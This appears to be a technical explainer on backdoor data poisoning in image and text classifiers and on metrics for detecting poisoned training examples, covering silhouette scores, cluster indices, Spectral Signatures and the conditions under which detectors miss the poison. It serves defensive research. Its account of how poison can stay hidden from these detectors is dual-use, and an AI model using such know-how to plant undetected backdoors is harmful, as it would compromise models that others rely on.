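# Measuring how far poisoned examples separate from clean ones inside a neural network

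## What is being measured: two groups of examples under one label

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. One way to plant it is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered examples to the training data and the victim then trains the model as usual. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard illustration, a classifier of US traffic signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%, so a user who checked the model on a held-out test set would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

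Inside a trained network, poisoned examples tend to produce activations that differ from those of clean examples with the same label. Since 2018, researchers have tried to measure this difference, mostly to find the poisoned examples and remove them. They use several metrics, which often give conflicting results.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) put a trigger on 150 training images and labelled them as class 0, airplanes. Class 0 is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. When the trigger was a small patch, the trained network classified 91.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.0% for a network trained on clean data. The poisoned network assigned 99.9% of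 triggered test images to the target class.

Those 150 images are 0.3% of the whole training set (the poison rate). If they all come from other classes, they are about 2.9% of the 5,150 images that now carry the target label. This second figure is the class poison fraction, ε, and most of the formulas depend on it. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) instead divides by the number of clean target-class images, which gives 3.0% here.

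Attackers often relabel the images they poison, but they don't have to. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, distinguish "dirty-label" poisoning, which changes the labels, from "clean-label" poisoning, in which the poisoned images keep a plausible label. Either way, the target class contains two groups of examples, one with the trigger and one without.

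### Where the comparison takes place

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. An input's representation is the vector of outputs, called activations, that a chosen layer produces for it. Qi and colleagues used a small image classifier called ResNet-20, in which the representation has 64 numbers, so every training image becomes a point in a 64-dimensional space.

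Researchers compare poisoned examples only with clean examples of the target class. Training pushes the classes apart, so the network represents a truck and an airplane differently whether or not anyone has tampered with the data. Comparing examples with the same label removes most of that difference. The remaining difference comes from how the network arrived at the label. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) argues that the network assigns the label to a clean example because of features that belong to the class, and to a poisoned one because of the trigger together with features of its original class.

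In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) give fairly direct evidence for the role of the trigger. They pasted a trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, and their poisoned traffic-sign classifiers still assigned at least 98.7% of these to the target class. The other classes also serve as a control. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, the activations of the poisoned "negative" class formed two visible clusters, while those of the untouched "positive" class did not.

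The same comparison fails on raw pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, plotted 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and found that the variation among ordinary photographs was much larger than the difference made by the trigger. The groups separated once the network had mapped the images to representations. They argue that training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger alone predicts the label very well.

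The measurement usually uses the output of the penultimate layer, the vector that feeds the final linear classifier. The network's answer depends on the input only through this vector, so whatever moves a triggered truck into the airplane class must affect the vector in some way. Clean airplanes and triggered trucks can both score highest for "airplane" from quite different positions, so the final classifier does not force the two groups together.

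Experiments partly support using the penultimate layer. Chen and colleagues detected poison in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, more reliably from the last hidden layer alone than with earlier layers included. Tran and colleagues got good results from many of the later layers and reported a slightly earlier one, the second-to-last residual unit, because on average it let them remove the most poisoned images. But the penultimate layer is a convention with known exceptions. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) found the largest difference between poisoned and clean examples at a "critical layer", which can come earlier in the network, as *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) notes. *FLARE* (2024) describes an attack with several target classes in which the poisoned examples separated much more in shallow and middle layers than in deep ones. This evidence is at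 best suggestive because it comes from t-SNE plots, two-dimensional pictures that distort distances.

### The two-group model

Nearly every formula in this field starts from the same simple assumptions about the target class. The clean representations have mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how they vary around the mean. A fraction ε of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned representations have the same covariance but a shifted mean, μ + Δ. For any direction u (a vector of length one), the clean variance along u is uᵀΣu, and its largest value is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of Σ.

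Someone who looks at the class as a whole sees the mixture of the two groups, which has

- mean: μ + εΔ
- covariance: Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The poison therefore moves the class mean by only a small part of Δ, about 3% in the CIFAR-10 case. It also adds variance, most of all along Δ and none perpendicular to it. With ε = 0.029, the factor ε(1 − ε) is about 0.028. If Δ is three clean standard deviations long, measured along its own direction, the variance in that direction grows by 9 × 0.028, or only about a quarter. For the variance to double, Δ would have to be almost six standard deviations long.

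Among other simplifications, the model treats the poisoned examples as one compact group, which they may not be. When Tang and colleagues poisoned a class with images from two source classes, the two sets of poisoned representations overlapped but did not merge completely, and still carried some information about their original classes. In that case, a single Δ is an average over subgroups.

Assuming equal covariances is also a convenience. Tang and colleagues do so explicitly to make estimation tractable, reasoning that variation such as lighting or pose should be similar in every class. Tran and colleagues need only a common upper bound on both covariances. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) simplify further. They subtract from each representation the part that a few known-clean examples can reproduce, then assume that both groups have an identity covariance, meaning equal variance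 in every direction and no correlations. But the covariances may differ. If the trigger dominates the representation as strongly as the pasted-trigger experiment suggests, poisoned examples should vary less than clean ones.

The clean examples in a class may also form natural subgroups, and Yang and colleagues warn that this legitimate variation can hide the poison. The model includes all of this variation in Σ, which measures how much the clean examples vary but not whether they form clusters. Means and covariances don't determine the shape of each group's distribution, so researchers who want probabilities usually also assume that the groups are Gaussian.

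### AUROC, elimination rate and attack success rate

Many of the measures give each example a score, with higher values meaning more suspicious. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every poisoned example scores higher than every clean one. AUROC requires no cutoff, and if the two score distributions stay fixed, it does not depend on how many examples are poisoned.

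A defender has to choose a cutoff that determines which examples to delete. The elimination rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples deleted. It means little without the share of clean examples deleted, which Qi and colleagues call the sacrifice rate, because deleting the whole class would remove every poisoned example.

The two grades can give quite different impressions of the same score. If the groups are Gaussian, the shift is again three standard deviations, and the score is the position along Δ, then the AUROC is 0.98, which sounds close to perfect. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times as many examples as they expect to be poisoned, which here means the 225 highest-scoring examples of 5,150. This removes about 124 of the 150 poisoned examples, an elimination rate of 83%, but it also deletes about 100 clean ones and leaves about 26 poisoned examples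 in the training set.

Researchers test separately whether 26 are enough to keep the backdoor working. They retrain the network and compute the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Definitions vary slightly. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) counts only inputs from outside the target class. The formula that Abbasi and colleagues give covers the whole test set, so it also counts airplanes correctly classified as airplanes as successful attacks.

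Attack success after retraining does not closely follow the elimination rate. In Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues' method removed 63.5% of the poisoned examples from an attack called ISSBA, and the attack's success rate fell from 95.3% to 1.1%. The same method removed 87.8% of the poisoned examples from another attack, Dynamic, but the retrained model still classified 72.4% of triggered images as the target class.

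### With the labels and without them

The separability of poisoned examples can mean how far they lie from the clean ones when the researcher knows which are which, or whether someone without that knowledge could find the poisoned group. Papers often conflate the two, but a large distance between the groups doesn't guarantee that someone could find the poisoned one without knowing in advance which examples belong to it.

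When each example's group is known, linear discriminant analysis gives the best separating direction. If the groups have the same covariance Σ and their means differ by Δ, that direction is Σ⁻¹Δ. Tang and colleagues explain that when the groups are unknown, finding Δ requires sorting the examples, and sorting them requires Δ. They therefore assign examples to groups at random, estimate the two means, compute the direction, reassign the examples, and repeat until the assignments stop changing.

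Hayase and colleagues show the gap by plotting the same set of representations, which includes 250 poisoned examples, in two ways. The first plot uses the two directions of greatest overall variance, which anyone can compute, and the poisoned examples are indistinguishable from the clean ones. The second uses the plane that best separates the known groups, and the poisoned examples are clearly separate. A search for directions of high variance misses this plane because the clean data vary little in it.

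Qi and colleagues computed a labelled silhouette score, which compares each example's distance to its own group with its distance to the other, and ran four unlabelled detectors on the same attacks. For the Blend attack, the silhouette was 0.26. The detectors of Chen and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues eliminated none of the poisoned examples, while Tran and colleagues' detector eliminated 53.8% and Hayase and colleagues' eliminated 96.4%. For two attacks designed to reduce separation, the silhouettes were 0.11 and 0.09, and no detector eliminated more than 13.3% of the poisoned examples, but a linear boundary fitted with the labels still showed a difference between the groups. If anything, these elimination rates overstate the detectors' performance, because Qi and colleagues trained with and without data augmentation and reported whichever result was better for each detector.

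"Without labels" also covers a range of conditions. Yang and colleagues describe a defender who does not know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much of it is, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. Few methods work with so little information. Tran and colleagues need an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. Tang and colleagues need a small set of clean data, and so do Yang and colleagues, who use 30 clean images per class. When Yang and colleagues ran SPECTRE for comparison, they gave it the target class and the number of poisoned examples, and called this set-up "semi-oracle".

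Two of the five measures exist in both versions, so the name of a measure alone does not settle which question a number answers.

| Measure | Computed with the labels | Computed without the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | Compares the true poisoned and clean groups (Qi and colleagues) | Compares two clusters that an algorithm has found (Chen and colleagues) |
| Outlier score along the top singular direction | Not needed for the score, only to grade it | Position along the direction of greatest variance in the class (Tran and colleagues) |
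| Mahalanobis distance | Length of Δ in units of the clean variation | Distance of each example from an estimated clean mean, after whitening, a rescaling that equalises the clean variance in all directions (Hayase and colleagues) |
| Linear probe | Accuracy of a linear classifier trained to tell the groups apart | None |
| Cluster sizes and tests for two groups | Not needed for the statistic, only to grade it | Share of the class in the smaller cluster (Chen and colleagues), or whether two groups fit better than one (Tang and colleagues) |

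## Silhouette scores and related cluster-quality indices

*Silhouettes* (Rousseeuw, 1987) introduced the silhouette as a graphical aid for judging cluster analyses, in which an algorithm divides unlabelled data into groups. The calculation works for any division of the data, including the true division into poisoned and clean examples.

For an example i, let

- a(i) = the average distance from i to the other members of its own group
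- b(i) = the average distance from i to the members of the other group (if there are several other groups, the smallest of these averages)

The silhouette of that example is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

An example that is alone in its group has no a(i), and by convention its silhouette is 0. The score for a whole dataset is usually the plain average of s(i) over all examples.

Suppose six examples lie on a line, with four clean ones at 0, 1, 2 and 5 and two poisoned ones at 6 and 8. The clean example at 5 is 5, 4 and 3 away from the other clean examples, so its mean distance to them is a = 4. It is 1 and 3 away from the poisoned ones, so its mean distance to them is b = 2. Its silhouette is (2 − 4)/4 = −0.5, which is negative because the example is closer on average to the poisoned group than to its own.

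| Position | Group | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | clean | 2.67 | 7 | 0.62 |
| 1 | clean | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 2 | clean | 2 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 5 | clean | 4 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 6 | poisoned | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | poisoned | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |

The average over the six examples is 0.43.

### The range, and why scores rarely approach 1

The silhouette ranges from −1 to 1. When a is smaller than b, the formula reduces to 1 − a/b, which lies between 0 and 1. When a is larger, it reduces to b/a − 1, which lies between −1 and 0. Qi and colleagues, whose paper is a common reference for silhouettes of poisoned data, wrongly give the range as 0 to 1. The error does not change their results, because all eight averages they report are positive, but it does affect how to read a low score, since 0 is the middle of the scale rather than the bottom.

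Silhouette scores near the maximum of 1 are mostly unattainable. Sträng and Dinh (2025), in *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering*, generated 400 points from five round clusters in 64 dimensions, the same number as in the ResNet-20 representation. The cluster centres were on average 65 units apart, almost eleven times the standard deviation of 6 in every direction. A clustering algorithm recovered all five clusters without error, yet the average silhouette was only 0.249. They also derived an upper limit of 0.376 for any clustering of those points. For two clusters about equally far apart with a standard deviation of 2, the silhouette was 0.673, and the limit showed that no other clustering could score higher.

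Poisoned and clean examples can be perfectly separated and still have a silhouette score of only 0.25, so the score is hard to interpret without some idea of the highest value the data allow.

### Variation in other directions dilutes the shift

The scores are low because the distance between two examples includes their differences in every direction, while in the two-group model the poison shifts the mean in only one. Two clean examples have an expected squared distance of 2 tr(Σ), where the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the clean variances over all directions. For a clean and a poisoned example, it is 2 tr(Σ) + ‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the mean shift.

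If the variance is spread over many directions, nearly all distances are close to the square roots of these two values. Every example then has a silhouette of about

s ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + ‖Δ‖²/(2 tr(Σ)))

which for small shifts is roughly ‖Δ‖²/(4 tr(Σ)). For the second of Sträng and Dinh's datasets, with two clusters, the formula gives 0.67, almost exactly what they measured.

For a shift of three clean standard deviations, the average silhouette is about 0.57 if the data vary only along Δ, but about 0.03 if they vary equally in 64 directions. It falls because the other 63 directions add the same amount to a and b, which moves their ratio towards 1. The position of each example along Δ gives an AUROC of 0.98 in both cases, so someone who knew Δ could separate the groups equally well.

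Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes the formula less exact. This unevenness can also make the dilution worse, because a shift of many standard deviations in a direction where the clean data hardly vary can still be small compared with the overall spread of the class. The poisoned examples that Qi and colleagues and others study may differ from the clean ones in such a direction, as in Hayase and colleagues' plots.

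### Averaging over examples or over groups

In the CIFAR-10 case, the poisoned examples make up only 2.9% of the examples being averaged. If every clean example had a silhouette of 0 and every poisoned one had a perfect 1, the class's score would be 0.029.

The alternative is to average within each cluster and then average the results. Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, compared the two methods on four synthetic clusters of 100 points, and both gave 0.623. They then added 5,000 points to the cluster farthest from the others. The average over examples rose by 41%, although the other clusters overlapped as much as before, and the average over clusters hardly changed. When the enlarged cluster was close to its neighbours, the average over examples fell instead. On a real dataset of forest types, whose smallest cluster was 3% the size of its largest,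 the two averages were 0.08 and 0.25.

Averaging the silhouette over examples or over groups gives similar results if the clean and poisoned groups have the same covariance, because their silhouettes are then about equal. The results differ if the poisoned examples vary less than the clean ones, which is plausible when the trigger dominates the representation. Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 1 in each of 64 directions, the poisoned ones have a variance of ¼ in each, and the group means are six clean standard deviations apart. Two clean examples are then typically 11.3 apart, a clean and a poisoned example 10.8, and two poisoned examples 5.7. The clean examples are closer to the poisoned group than to one another, so their silhouette is about −0.05, while that of the poisoned examples is about 0.47. The average over examples is −0.03, and the average over groups is 0.21.

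A flat boundary would separate these two groups almost perfectly, but the silhouette score averaged over examples is below zero, which a reader would normally take as a sign that the grouping is wrong.

Most published silhouette scores are averages over examples, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues note that scikit-learn, a popular Python library, offers only this kind. Analysts also often compute the score on a random subset, because the number of distances grows with the square of the number of examples. A random sample of 100 from the poisoned airplane class would contain only about three poisoned examples, and about one such sample in twenty would contain none. Pavlopoulos and colleagues recommend drawing the same number from each group, which is easy when the group labels are known.

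Sträng and Dinh warn that when the score is averaged over groups, a few small groups of outliers can raise it and hide poor structure in the rest of the data. This matters a lot when someone compares several possible splits and keeps the one with the highest average, but less when the groups are the true poisoned and clean examples, since nobody is choosing those to get a high score.

### Comparing scores from different networks

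Silhouettes have prompted a similar argument in single-cell biology, where researchers combine measurements of cells from several laboratories into one representation and use the silhouette to check whether cells of the same known type end up together. In *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) object that the silhouette was meant for comparing a clustering algorithm's groupings within one representation, whereas these researchers take the groups from outside labels and compare scores across representations.

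Both objections apply to poisoned data. The labelled silhouette uses groups defined by external labels, and each poisoned network produces its own representation, so comparing silhouettes for several attacks means comparing scores across representations. Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated three very different arrangements of labelled points that all scored 0.65 on a silhouette rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also simulated three arrangements that separated cell types equally well for a biologist's purposes, but these scored 0.86, 0.77 and 0.93 because the silhouette is higher for compact, round groups.

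They recommend dropping the unadjusted silhouette for this purpose. Some of their case doesn't apply when the only groups are poisoned and clean, because it concerns a problem that arises only with three or more groups, where b depends on the nearest group alone. But the silhouette still depends on the shape of the groups. If one attack has a silhouette of 0.3 and another 0.4, the second may have a larger shift, or its network may represent clean airplanes more compactly.

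### The silhouette of a split that k-means has found

Without the labels, a defender has to find the groups first, usually with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters by reducing the total squared distance between the points and their cluster means. The silhouette score of these clusters can differ a lot from the score of the true split between clean and poisoned examples.

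On the six points above, k-means with two clusters puts 0, 1 and 2 in one cluster and 5, 6 and 8 in the other. The clean example at 5 is now grouped with the poisoned ones, but the average silhouette rises from 0.43 to 0.68. The score would be 0.68 even if all six examples were clean. A high score for a k-means split shows that the data divide fairly well into two parts, and poison is only one possible reason.

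Chen and colleagues' method, Activation Clustering, uses the silhouette score to judge whether a class contains poison. It takes the last hidden layer's activations for one class and reduces them to ten numbers per example, since distances discriminate poorly in high dimensions. It then runs k-means with two clusters. K-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean, so the defender needs the silhouette score to judge the split. They expected two clusters to fit a poisoned class well and a clean class badly. If the score is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as the poison.

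They computed the score for ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. Most came from MNIST, including a "7+" class that merged the digits 7, 8 and 9. Two came from LISA, a set of US traffic signs, and one from the film reviews.

| Class | Share poisoned | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 15% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 1 | 15% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| MNIST 2 | 15% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
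| MNIST 3 | 15% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 4 | 15% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| MNIST 5 | 15% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| MNIST 7+ | 15% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| LISA speed limit | 15% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| LISA warning | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 10% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

A randomly chosen poisoned class scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 93% of the time, counting ties as half. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no trusted data. Here, a threshold of 0.10 falsely flags three clean classes, while 0.15 flags no clean classes but misses three poisoned ones. A threshold of 0.12 would catch eight of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms, but a defender would need to have seen the table to know to choose it.

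Chen and colleagues also write that a poisoned class scored consistently higher than the same class without poison, so a defender with trusted data could choose a better threshold. In their own figures, however, the warning signs scored 0.09 with or without poison, even though k-means had separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones with 100% accuracy. The class covers many kinds of sign, from pedestrian crossings to road dips, and its poison came from two source classes. Both groups were therefore probably broad, which makes each example's average distance to the rest of its cluster large and keeps the silhouette low even when the clusters correctly separate poisoned from clean examples.

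In the end, they preferred to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and check whether it still assigned those examples to their given label, rather than rely on the silhouette or other methods they tried, such as a rule based on cluster size. They also tried the gap statistic, another way to compare one cluster with two, and found it largely unsuccessful.

### When clean data score as high as data with triggers

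*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests the same score on backdoors that nobody planted. The researchers searched 56 models trained on clean data for working triggers and found 315. One was a patch of roughly 22 by 22 pixels that made an image classifier assign about 94% of 50,000 test photographs to a single class.

Tao and colleagues then applied Activation Clustering to sets of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Some sets contained only clean images, and others also contained images with one of these natural triggers. If the method worked, the sets with triggered images should have scored higher. But the two ranges of scores overlapped heavily, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. The researchers argue that natural triggers resemble features the network has learned from ordinary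 data, so the triggered images do not form a separate group. They show the scores only as plots, so the overlap is hard to quantify.

This is weaker evidence about planted backdoors than it may seem, because the networks never trained on triggered images and so had no opportunity to develop the separate representation Chen and colleagues were looking for. The scores of the clean sets are more relevant, because they don't depend on the kind of backdoor. Some clean ImageNet classes evidently divide into two parts well enough to look poisoned. Small samples may explain some of this, since the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, but a threshold tuned on handwritten digits and traffic signs is still unlikely to carry over to ImageNet.

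### The Davies–Bouldin and Calinski–Harabasz indices

Two older indices measure much the same thing with distances to group means instead of distances between pairs of examples. Caliński and Harabasz proposed theirs in 1974 and Davies and Bouldin followed in 1979. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ members, n examples in total and means m₁ and m₂, they are

- Davies–Bouldin: (S₁ + S₂)/‖m₁ − m₂‖, where S₁ and S₂ are the average distances of each group's members from their own mean. Lower values indicate better separation.
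- Calinski–Harabasz: (n₁n₂/n)‖m₁ − m₂‖² divided by W/(n − 2), where W is the sum of squared distances of all examples from their own group's mean. Higher values indicate better separation.

With more than two groups, the Davies–Bouldin index averages the worst ratio for each group, and the Calinski–Harabasz index compares the variance between all the groups with the variance within them. Neither index has an upper limit.

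On the six points, both indices give the k-means split a better score than the true one, just as the silhouette does.

| Index | True groups | k-means clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette (higher is better) | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Calinski–Harabasz (higher is better) | 8.3 | 25.6 |

The indices differ mainly in how group size affects them. Davies–Bouldin weights the spreads of the poisoned and clean groups equally, however few poisoned examples there are. Calinski–Harabasz depends strongly on group size and is roughly nε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/tr(Σ) in the two-group model. With 64 directions of equal variance and a shift of three standard deviations, the airplane class with its 150 poisoned examples scores about 20. If half of the 5,150 examples were poisoned and the shift stayed the same, it would score about 180. Davies–Bouldin would be about 5.3 in both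 cases. Calinski–Harabasz also doubles when the dataset doubles, so its values are comparable only between classes of similar size with similar amounts of poison.

Both indices have the same dilution problem, because they compare the length of Δ with the spread of the data across all directions combined.

The Calinski–Harabasz formula also helps explain which split k-means finds, because for a fixed number of clusters, minimising the squared distances to the cluster means also maximises this index. If the clean data are Gaussian, cutting them in half across their widest direction produces a between-group variance of about 0.64λ₁, where λ₁ is the variance in that direction. Separating the poison produces ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class and Δ is the shift between the clean and poisoned means. If the shift is perpendicular to the widest direction and 2.9% of the class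 is poisoned, k-means will isolate the poison only when the shift is longer than about 4.7√λ₁. At 15%, the share in most of Chen and colleagues' classes, about 2.2√λ₁ is enough. When the shift is shorter than the threshold, k-means divides the class along its natural variation, and the silhouette of that split does not measure how far the poisoned examples separate from the clean ones.

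## Outlier scores along the top singular directions

A silhouette score counts variation in every direction, which dilutes the shift that the poison causes. The outlier score that Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018 avoids this by using only the direction in which the class varies most. It works very well when the poison causes that variation, but it can do worse than random guessing when the variation comes from natural differences among the clean examples.

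Their algorithm, Spectral Signatures, has six steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and collect the representations of all n examples that carry a given label.
2. Subtract the class mean from each representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
3. Find the top right singular vector of M. This is the unit vector v that makes ‖Mv‖², the sum of the squared projections, as large as possible. Statisticians also know it as the first principal component.
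4. Give each example the score ((r − r̄) · v)², where r is its representation and r̄ is the class mean.
5. Delete the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores. In this step only, ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, not a fraction.
6. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

The square in step 4 matters because v and −v are both solutions, and the software may return either. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a later method for removing backdoors, leaves out the square and flags examples whose projection is far above the mean. This avoids flagging clean examples far below it, but the method needs a rule for choosing the sign of v, because otherwise the poisoned examples could receive the lowest scores in the class.

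The score ranks examples but doesn't indicate whether a class contains any poison. A clean class also has a direction of greatest variance, and step 5 deletes examples from it too. With a bound of 500, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would lose 7,500 images, about 15% of the training set. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, point out that the original evaluation assumed the defender knew the target class.

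The method removed nearly all the poisoned images in that evaluation. Tran and colleagues tested 18 small triggers on CIFAR-10, each once with 250 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000 and once with 500. With 500, the method missed at most seven. With 250, it removed every poisoned image for nine of the triggers and missed 57 in the worst case. In that case, the network had not learned the backdoor very well, since it assigned only 74% of triggered test images to the target class.

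### The separability lemma

Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the method should work. They call the clean and poisoned groups ε-spectrally separable, where ε is again the poisoned fraction of the class, if some threshold t satisfies both of these:

- less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie further than t from the class mean, measured along v
- less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie closer than t

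The definition does not guarantee that deleting the most extreme ε of the class removes all the poison, though they write that it essentially does. With 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned examples, ε is 1/11, so the definition allows up to 454 clean examples beyond the threshold. If all of these scored higher than the poison, deleting 750 examples would remove only 296 of the 500 poisoned ones.

Their main lemma says that the groups are separable if the variance of each is at most σ² in every direction and

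‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The proof has two parts, and the first shows that v points roughly along Δ. The covariance of the whole class is the average covariance within the groups plus ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, so the variance along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The variance along v is at least as large, because v is the direction of greatest variance. Variation within the groups accounts for at most σ² of the variance along v, so the rest must come from the difference between the means. When Δ is as long as the lemma requires, the squared length of its projection onto v is at least two-thirds of ‖Δ‖².

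The two means are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of either group lies more than σ/√ε from its mean, so a threshold between the two means leaves few examples of either group on the wrong side.

This second part contains a small error. The score measures distance from the mean of the whole class, which the poison has shifted. This shift multiplies the gap between the groups by 1 − 2ε, a factor that the published proof omits. Correcting the argument at ε = 1/11 raises the constant from 6 to about 7. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary, and their version for finite samples uses 10.

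### When the poison direction becomes the top direction

The lemma uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, so it requires a much larger shift than most data would need. The two-group model, in which the class has covariance Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, gives a more realistic condition.

Suppose Δ lies along one of the eigenvectors of Σ, and let λ_Δ be the clean variance in that direction. Adding the poison then leaves all the eigenvectors where they were and changes a single eigenvalue, which grows from λ_Δ to λ_Δ + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The largest of the other eigenvalues is still λ₁, unless Δ already lay along the top direction. The poison direction therefore becomes the top direction when

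λ_Δ + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > λ₁

or, rearranged, when ‖Δ‖² > (λ₁ − λ_Δ)/(ε(1 − ε)). For small ε this is at most about λ₁/ε, a sixth of what the lemma requires.

In real data, Δ rarely lies exactly along an eigenvector, so v turns gradually from the direction in which the clean data varies most towards Δ as the poison adds more variance.

This condition determines only which direction the score uses. How well the score separates poisoned examples from clean ones depends on the length of Δ relative to √λ_Δ, the standard deviation of the clean examples along Δ.

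### Checking the condition against published figures

Tran and colleagues published enough statistics to test both conditions for two attacks, one with airplanes labelled as birds and one with cars labelled as cats. They report how far the class mean moved when they added the poison, and the top three singular values with and without it.

| Class | Movement of the mean | 1st singular value | 2nd | 3rd |
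|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | – | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds + planes | 6.194 | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | – | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats + cars | 7.343 | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The rest of this subsection is calculated from those figures, assuming 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, as in the paper's plots of the scores. Poisoning moves the mean by εΔ, so with ε = 1/11 the full shift Δ is eleven times as long as that movement, about 68 for the birds. The variance along a singular direction is the squared singular value of M divided by the number of examples, so the largest clean variance for the birds is 1,194²/5,000, or about 285.

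| Quantity | Birds + planes | Cats + cars |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shift, ‖Δ‖ | 68 | 81 |
| ‖Δ‖² | 4,600 | 6,500 |
| Largest clean variance, λ₁ | 285 | 207 |
| Variance added by the poison, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² | 384 | 539 |
| Largest variance with the poison included | 473 | 645 |
| ‖Δ‖² that the lemma requires | 18,800 | 13,700 |
| ‖Δ‖² that the two-group condition requires, at most | 3,500 | 2,500 |

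‖Δ‖² is only a quarter of what the lemma requires in the bird attack and half in the cat attack, yet Tran and colleagues report that the scores of poisoned and clean images separate clearly. The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a shift that fails it may still be easy to detect. Both attacks satisfy the two-group condition, even if λ_Δ is zero.

The other singular values fit the same account, because the poison seems to have added a new top direction and moved the old ones down one place. The top two values for the clean birds were 1,194 and 1,116, and the second and third values for the poisoned class are 1,207 and 1,130. The cats show the same pattern.

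Subtracting the variance that the poison added from the largest variance in the poisoned class leaves about 90 for the birds and 106 for the cats. If v lies along Δ, these values are estimates of λ_Δ, and the shifts are more than seven clean standard deviations long, which is enough to separate poisoned examples from clean ones almost perfectly.

The paper's text attributes the singular values to the centred matrix of representations, as assumed here, but the table's caption attributes them to the covariance matrix. The figures fit the text better. If 1,017 were the largest clean variance among the cats, adding 539 could raise it to at most 1,556 under the two-group model, but the reported value is 1,884. The caption could be right only if the poisoned cars varied several times as much as the clean cats.

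### Vector norms and random directions

Tran and colleagues compared their score with two simpler ones, the length (norm) of each representation and its projection onto a random vector. The norms separated poisoned examples from clean ones somewhat, but the two groups overlapped substantially. The random projection did not separate them well enough either.

The norms may have done poorly because they measure only distance from the origin, which the poison hardly changed for the mean of the bird class. In the published figures, adding the poison moved that mean by 6.2 but raised its norm only from 78.75 to 78.86, so the shift was almost perpendicular to the mean. An equal shift straight outwards would have changed the norm much more.

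Outlier scores along a random direction are diluted in the same way as silhouettes. In d dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/d of ‖Δ‖² and 1/d of the total clean variance, tr(Σ). The shift along it is therefore about ‖Δ‖/√tr(Σ) clean standard deviations, the same ratio that determines the silhouette. The top singular direction does better only because it is computed from the data, and the poison has to be strong enough to influence that direction.

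### When the top direction misses the poison

If λ₁ is large, poisoned examples can be shifted by many clean standard deviations in some direction without affecting v. Suppose 2.9% of a class is poisoned, as in the CIFAR-10 case. The clean variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poisoned and clean means differ by 10 in the second direction. That is ten clean standard deviations, so someone who knew the direction could separate the groups almost without error. But the poison raises the variance there only from 1 to about 3.8, so v is still the direction whose variance is 100. In the two-group model, poisoned and clean examples have identical distributions along v, so the score has an AUROC of 0.5.

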